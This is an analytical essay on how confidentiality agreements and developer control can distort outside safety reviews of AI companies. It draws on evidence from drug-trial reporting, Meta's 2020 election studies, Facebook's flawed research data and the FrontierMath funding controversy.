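Anyone with an account can test a chatbot and save the answers. The tester needs no NDA and owns the evidence, but may be breaking the developer's terms of use. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that leading companies' terms prohibited this kind of safety research, so testers risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. The terms barred researchers, for example, from jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to national security. None of the seven major developers the brief examined offered researchers comprehensive protection.

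One proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a developer's promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. More than 350 researchers and advocates supported this in an open letter in March 2024. The idea comes from computer security, where many companies already promise not to sue people who look for flaws and report them responsibly. At the 2024 workshop described by Stanford HAI, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing legal protections cover security testing but need to extend explicitly to testing for problems such as bias and harmful answers. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind added that it is often unclear whom to tell about a flaw in a model, because the flaw may affect every company that builds on that model.

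Developers reasonably worry that someone trying to get instructions for a weapon will claim to be a researcher. A safe harbour can address this by excluding tests that cause real harm and requiring testers to report dangerous results privately first. It could also protect testers from losing their accounts, which is a more likely punishment for most of them than a lawsuit. The EU code's ban on retaliation is a partial safe harbour, but it covers only evaluators whom the developer has accepted.

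Even with full protection, testers can measure only how a product responds to their own prompts. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 1,000 messages from invented users in distress and gets a harmful reply to 20 of them, a failure rate of 2%. If 1,000 real users send such messages each day, about 20 might receive a harmful reply, but if 100,000 do, about 2,000 might. Only the developer knows how many users send them. Real users may also write differently from the tester, or talk to the chatbot for weeks before anything goes wrong.

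Agents inside an AI company are even harder to examine, because outsiders have no account through which to test them. The two researchers found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki only because the wiki was public and the agents had edited it. If the agents had used a message board on OpenAI's own servers, outside testing would not have revealed it.

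## Judging how confidentiality terms affect the findings

Reviewers who see a developer's private records have usually accepted limits on what they may study or publish. Those limits can distort a review in five ways:

- **Invitation.** The developer chooses the reviewer, and may choose one it expects to be sympathetic.
- **Scope.** The agreement leaves out questions or records that could produce bad news.
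- **Suppression.** An unfavourable report never appears.
- **Wording.** The report appears, but its language is milder than the evidence supports.
- **Repeatability.** Nobody else can get the records, so mistakes go uncorrected.

A developer needs some control over the text to suppress or reword a report, but it can cause the other three problems without that control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to bring in outsiders to test its safeguards "if we deem that a deployment warrants" it, so the company alone decides whether to invite them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that outside evaluators mostly test models after the developer has added safeguards. Their reports may be accurate but can't establish what the model could do without those safeguards.

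### When unfavourable reports disappear

Suppose ten developers each undergo a review, and five of them are unsafe. A review is favourable for 90% of safe developers and 20% of unsafe ones. On average, the results are:

| Result | Safe developers | Unsafe developers | Share that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 4.5 | 1 | 18% |
| Unfavourable | 0.5 | 4 | 89% |

If the unfavourable reviews are withheld without notice, readers see only the favourable ones. Of these, 18% concern unsafe developers, the same share as if every report were published, but readers lose the warnings in the unfavourable reviews. Suppose another ten developers, half of them unsafe, were never reviewed. Readers can't tell these from the developers whose reports were withheld, so they know only that about 62% of the developers without a published report are unsafe.

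If the public knows which reviews began, a developer whose report is missing is unsafe 89% of the time. A public list of reviews in progress would therefore undo much of the damage without revealing any records. The figure is lower if reports also go missing for innocent reasons. For example, it falls to 75% if a fifth of the favourable reports are merely late.

Published reports are less reliable when unfavourable ones are reworded than when they are withheld. If developers have half of the unfavourable reports softened to read as favourable, 39% of the apparently favourable reports concern unsafe developers. A list of reviews would not help, because no report is missing.

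### Clinical trials

Medical researchers can measure both suppression and rewording because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds a fuller set of results than journals publish. Companies seeking approval for a drug must give the FDA the results of all mid- and late-stage trials, including the disappointing ones.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) compared the FDA's reviews of 30 trials of four newer antidepressants with the journal articles about them. The FDA had judged 15 trials positive and 15 negative. The articles matched the FDA's judgment on all the positive trials but on only seven of the negative ones. Journal articles covered both positive trials of vilazodone but none of its five negative trials.

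Other negative trials looked more favorable in the journals than in the FDA's files. The FDA found no statistically significant benefit in two trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, but the published results reported a significant benefit. Across the four drugs, the average benefit over a placebo was 0.29 standard deviations in the journals, about a fifth higher than the 0.24 in the FDA's files.

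The record was worse for 12 older antidepressants, which were tested in 74 trials. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports that 38 of these trials were positive and that all but one of the 38 were published in journals. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, 23 of the 74 remained unpublished, and each drug's benefit was 10% to 41% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals.

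Turner and colleagues found that accurate reporting of negative trials rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones. Between the two groups' approvals, new rules required companies to register trials, and a 2007 law required them to report results. Registering trials is similar to listing reviews in progress, so the improvement is encouraging. However, the newer group contains only four drugs, and other things also changed in those years.

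#### Sponsors' rights over publication

The FDA comparisons show that unfavourable results disappeared or changed, but not that contracts were responsible. A company may decline to publish its own results, or academics may lose interest in a drug that failed.

For *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (2016), Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues read the plans for 647 trials with industry involvement that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved from 2000 to 2003. Of these plans, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication. Among those 456, 393 gave the company a right to block or at least review articles, and only 39 left the academics free to publish.

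Kasenda and colleagues later found journal articles for 240 of the 393 restricted trials (61%) and 28 of the 39 unrestricted ones (72%). Critics would expect a difference in this direction, but it could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 26 percentage points). The two groups also differed in other ways. For example, academics ran 25 of the 39 unrestricted trials but ten of the 393 restricted ones. Because the plans were often vague, the researchers had to count a right to comment together with a right to block, though blocking is probably much more harmful.

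Their evidence on disclosure is stronger. About three quarters of the articles on restricted trials didn't mention the company's rights. Of 25 articles that implied the authors had been free to publish, 18 were about trials whose plans contained a restriction. So a safety reviewer's silence about its contract is poor evidence that the contract was permissive.

Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, used freedom-of-information requests to study 42 Danish trials from 2012 and 2013. Companies restricted publication in 29 of the 32 trials they fully sponsored. In 13 of the 42 trials, investigators had to follow the sponsor's comments on their articles. Paludan-Müller's team also had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, so they couldn't share the detailed data with anyone who wanted to check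 their work.

### The Meta studies of the 2020 election

Before the 2020 US election, Facebook (now Meta) invited academics to study how its platforms affected politics. The terms were better than those in most AI reviews. Facebook (2020) announced that the researchers would register their plans in advance and publish in free-to-read journals, and that it planned to release de-identified data for others to check. The academics took no money from the company and had the final say over methods and interpretation. Meta could refuse things on privacy or legal grounds, but Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that it had no right to approve the papers before publication.

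The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who spent more than 500 hours in its meetings and interviewed 41 people. Hendrix (2023) interviewed Wagner for *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* after the first four papers appeared. Wagner called the research rigorous and trustworthy but didn't consider the project a model for others, because it was "independence by permission".

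Wagner's account includes possible examples of four of the five distortions:

- **Invitation.** Meta worked with academics already connected to an earlier data-sharing project, whom one could regard as pre-vetted.
- **Scope.** Meta wouldn't let the academics invent new changes to its platforms and test them. It also steered them towards finishing first the papers that its own staff expected to show the smallest effects. These were also the quickest to write, so the motive is unclear.
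- **Wording.** Meta couldn't rewrite the papers, but its executive Nick Clegg issued a statement about them that Wagner thought went beyond the evidence. Meta had wanted to release it before the papers came out, and held back when the academics objected.
- **Repeatability.** The academics never had the raw data. They could check code and watch Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen.

Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one case, Meta refused a team's request for data on who follows whom. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used such data and that another paper in the project was using it. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Reviewers who ask precise questions can reduce the risk of missing relevant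 information by also asking an open one, such as "What else do you have that bears on this?"

#### The dispute over the algorithm

One of the four papers compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with a feed showing the newest posts first. According to Thorp and Vinson (2024), in *Context matters in social media*, people with the chronological feed spent less time on the site, but their political attitudes hardly changed. The algorithmic feed showed 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological one.

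The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. Another team pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during that period to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that the paper on the experiment hadn't reported them. Using other data from Meta, they estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24% while the changes were probably in effect. The experiment may therefore have made the ordinary algorithm look better than it was.

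If the changes had cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 22% less of it than the chronological feed, instead of 40.9% less. The benefit would shrink by nearly half. This is only a rough estimate because the two teams measured untrustworthy content differently.

The original team replied that its results applied to the algorithm in use at the time and that its conclusions stood. Meta said it had been forthcoming about the changes. Wagner said the company had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

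Nobody has shown that Meta meant to mislead anyone, but a company can change the system under study without editing the report. An AI developer could do this by adding a filter halfway through an evaluation, so the contract should require it to tell the reviewer about every change to the model, its safeguards and its monitoring until the report is published.

### The incomplete data for Social Science One

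Social Science One, a group founded in 2018, gave academics access to Facebook data on how people interacted with web links. Researchers used the data for about two years before learning that it covered only about half of Facebook's American users, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). Facebook had left out people with no detectable political leanings.

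That omission could seriously distort a study of misinformation. Suppose false stories make up 4% of the links that politically engaged users see and 1% of the links that others see. If the two groups see the same number of links, the true average is 2.5%, but a researcher who had data only on the politically engaged users would report 4%.

ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* describes how Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the numbers in the data Facebook gave researchers didn't match those in its public report on popular posts. Facebook called it a technical error and apologised to the researchers. Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* quotes a news report saying the error had affected an unknown number of papers.

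A single mistake in Facebook's data misled many researchers, and about three dozen were on the call when the company apologised. Several teams working from the same data can correct each other's calculations, but they will all miss the same gap in the data.

### Who gets invited

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers about social media in leading journals. They looked for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but readers could have learned of a tie from only 20%. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

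A tenth of the 1,210 authors accounted for 79% of company support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Papers with company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work.

The pattern fits the suspicion that companies prefer research that blames users rather than products. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues stress that they can't tell whether company ties changed what scientists studied or companies chose scientists who already had convenient interests. Either way, the literature has too little research on the platforms. AI developers could produce the same imbalance by repeatedly inviting reviewers whose methods suit them, even if every reviewer is honest.

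### The FrontierMath contract

The clearest documented case in AI of a contract that kept readers from learning something they needed to know involves FrontierMath, a test made up of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The research institute Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. On December 20, OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and said it had scored just over 25% on the test, while earlier models had scored less than 2%, as Fortune (2025) reported. The public learned only around then that OpenAI had funded the test.

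In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 launch. Replying to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that the contract also prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI's promise not to train on them was only verbal.

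The contract explains only part of the secrecy. According to the LessWrong post, as The Decoder reported, the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Epoch says it could have told all of them that an AI company was sponsoring the work but told only some. Besiroglu said Epoch should have made openness with the mathematicians a non-negotiable condition.

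The delay affected how much trust o3's score deserved, though not the score itself. Readers who thought no AI company had seen the problems had no reason to ask whether OpenAI had used them to improve the model. Epoch addressed this by not giving OpenAI the answers to 50 problems.

Epoch was always free to test models and publish the results. When it tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in 2025, the model scored around 10%. BusinessGhana reported that this matched a lower figure OpenAI had published in December, and that OpenAI may have used more computing power or different problems to get its higher score. Epoch's independent test gave the public a more realistic picture of the model's performance within months.

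The problems also contained mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 more, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page. It had used AI to help find many of the errors. A second group of mathematicians, working under an NDA, might have caught some of them earlier without making the problems public.

### What is known about AI reviews

No published study appears to compare AI evaluations that developers could block with ones they couldn't. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compares the subjects covered by developers' own evaluations and outside ones, but it doesn't examine approval rights.

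*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) is somewhat more relevant. It covers 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. Evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power, funding or access to models were at most partially independent. But Adan and colleagues judged independence from the arrangements and did not test whether the arrangements changed any findings.

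*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market in which developers can pay to learn more about how the hidden part of a test is scored. One simulated developer gained market share while devoting slightly less effort to safety. The simulation had too few runs to establish its effects firmly, and it can show only what might happen under its assumptions.

A direct comparison of findings under different confidentiality terms would need many reviews. For example, if approval rights raised the share of favourable reports from 60% to 80%, a study would need about 80 reviews with those rights and 80 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to account for developers that agree to freer terms because they expect good results.

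Copying the FDA studies' method would be easier. A regulator, or a researcher under an NDA, could compare reviewers' private reports with the published versions and count the conclusions that were dropped or softened. METR's private reports to the four companies in its Frontier Risk Report would be a good place to start.

Until someone does this, the evidence for AI is much weaker than for medicine or social media:

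| Distortion | Evidence from other fields | Evidence from AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Measured: company support goes to few academics. Inferred: this affects the findings | Inferred from developers' power to choose |
| Scope | Observed: Meta refused some experiments and data | Admitted: reviewers list questions they could not pursue |
| Suppression | Measured: negative drug trials disappear more often | Inferred: companies could leave METR's pilot silently, but nobody outside knows whether any did |
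| Wording | Measured: journals present some failed trials as successes | Admitted: METR says its need for good relationships influenced some judgement calls |
| Repeatability | Observed: an error in Facebook's data lasted about two years | Observed in one case: fuller records corrected early misreadings of the Hugging Face attack |

We can't tell from METR's admission how large the effect was. Others have inferred from evaluators' incentives that they face the same pressure. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that assessors may avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that evaluators may soften findings if they hope for more work from the developer or become close to its staff. It also warns that restrictive terms can stop evaluators from following up on unexpected results.

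### Whether the access is worth the restrictions

Defenders of NDAs argue that reviewers would never see the evidence without them. Wagner supports this from experience, saying the academics could not have written several of the Meta papers without the company's cooperation.

The example of the ten developers can test this argument. Suppose reviewers without an NDA can examine only the public products, and so miss more problems. They still give favourable reports to 90% of the safe developers, but now they also give them to 60% of the unsafe ones.

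| Kind of review | Favourable reports that concern unsafe developers | Unsafe developers publicly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Public products only, everything published | 40% | 2 of 5 |
| Confidential records, everything published | 18% | 4 of 5 |
| Confidential records, unfavourable reports vanish | 18% | None |
| Confidential records, half of the unfavourable reports softened | 39% | 2 of 5 |

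On these assumptions, confidential access is clearly better than testing the public product if every report is published. If unfavourable reports are withheld, a favourable report is still more reliable than one based on the public product, but readers can't tell which developers failed unless there is a list of all the reviews that were started. If developers can get half of the unfavourable reports softened, readers learn little more than they would from tests of the public product, which need no NDA.

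The argument for NDAs therefore justifies keeping the records secret, but not controlling the conclusions. Companies have sometimes granted access without that control. Meta shared data with Bagchi and colleagues under an agreement and did not review their critical letter. The academics in the election project saw much more of Meta's internal workings, and the company had no right to approve their papers.

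Some developers might still refuse to share records unless they can veto the resulting report. The four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report accepted a report they couldn't veto, though perhaps only because each could withdraw from it.
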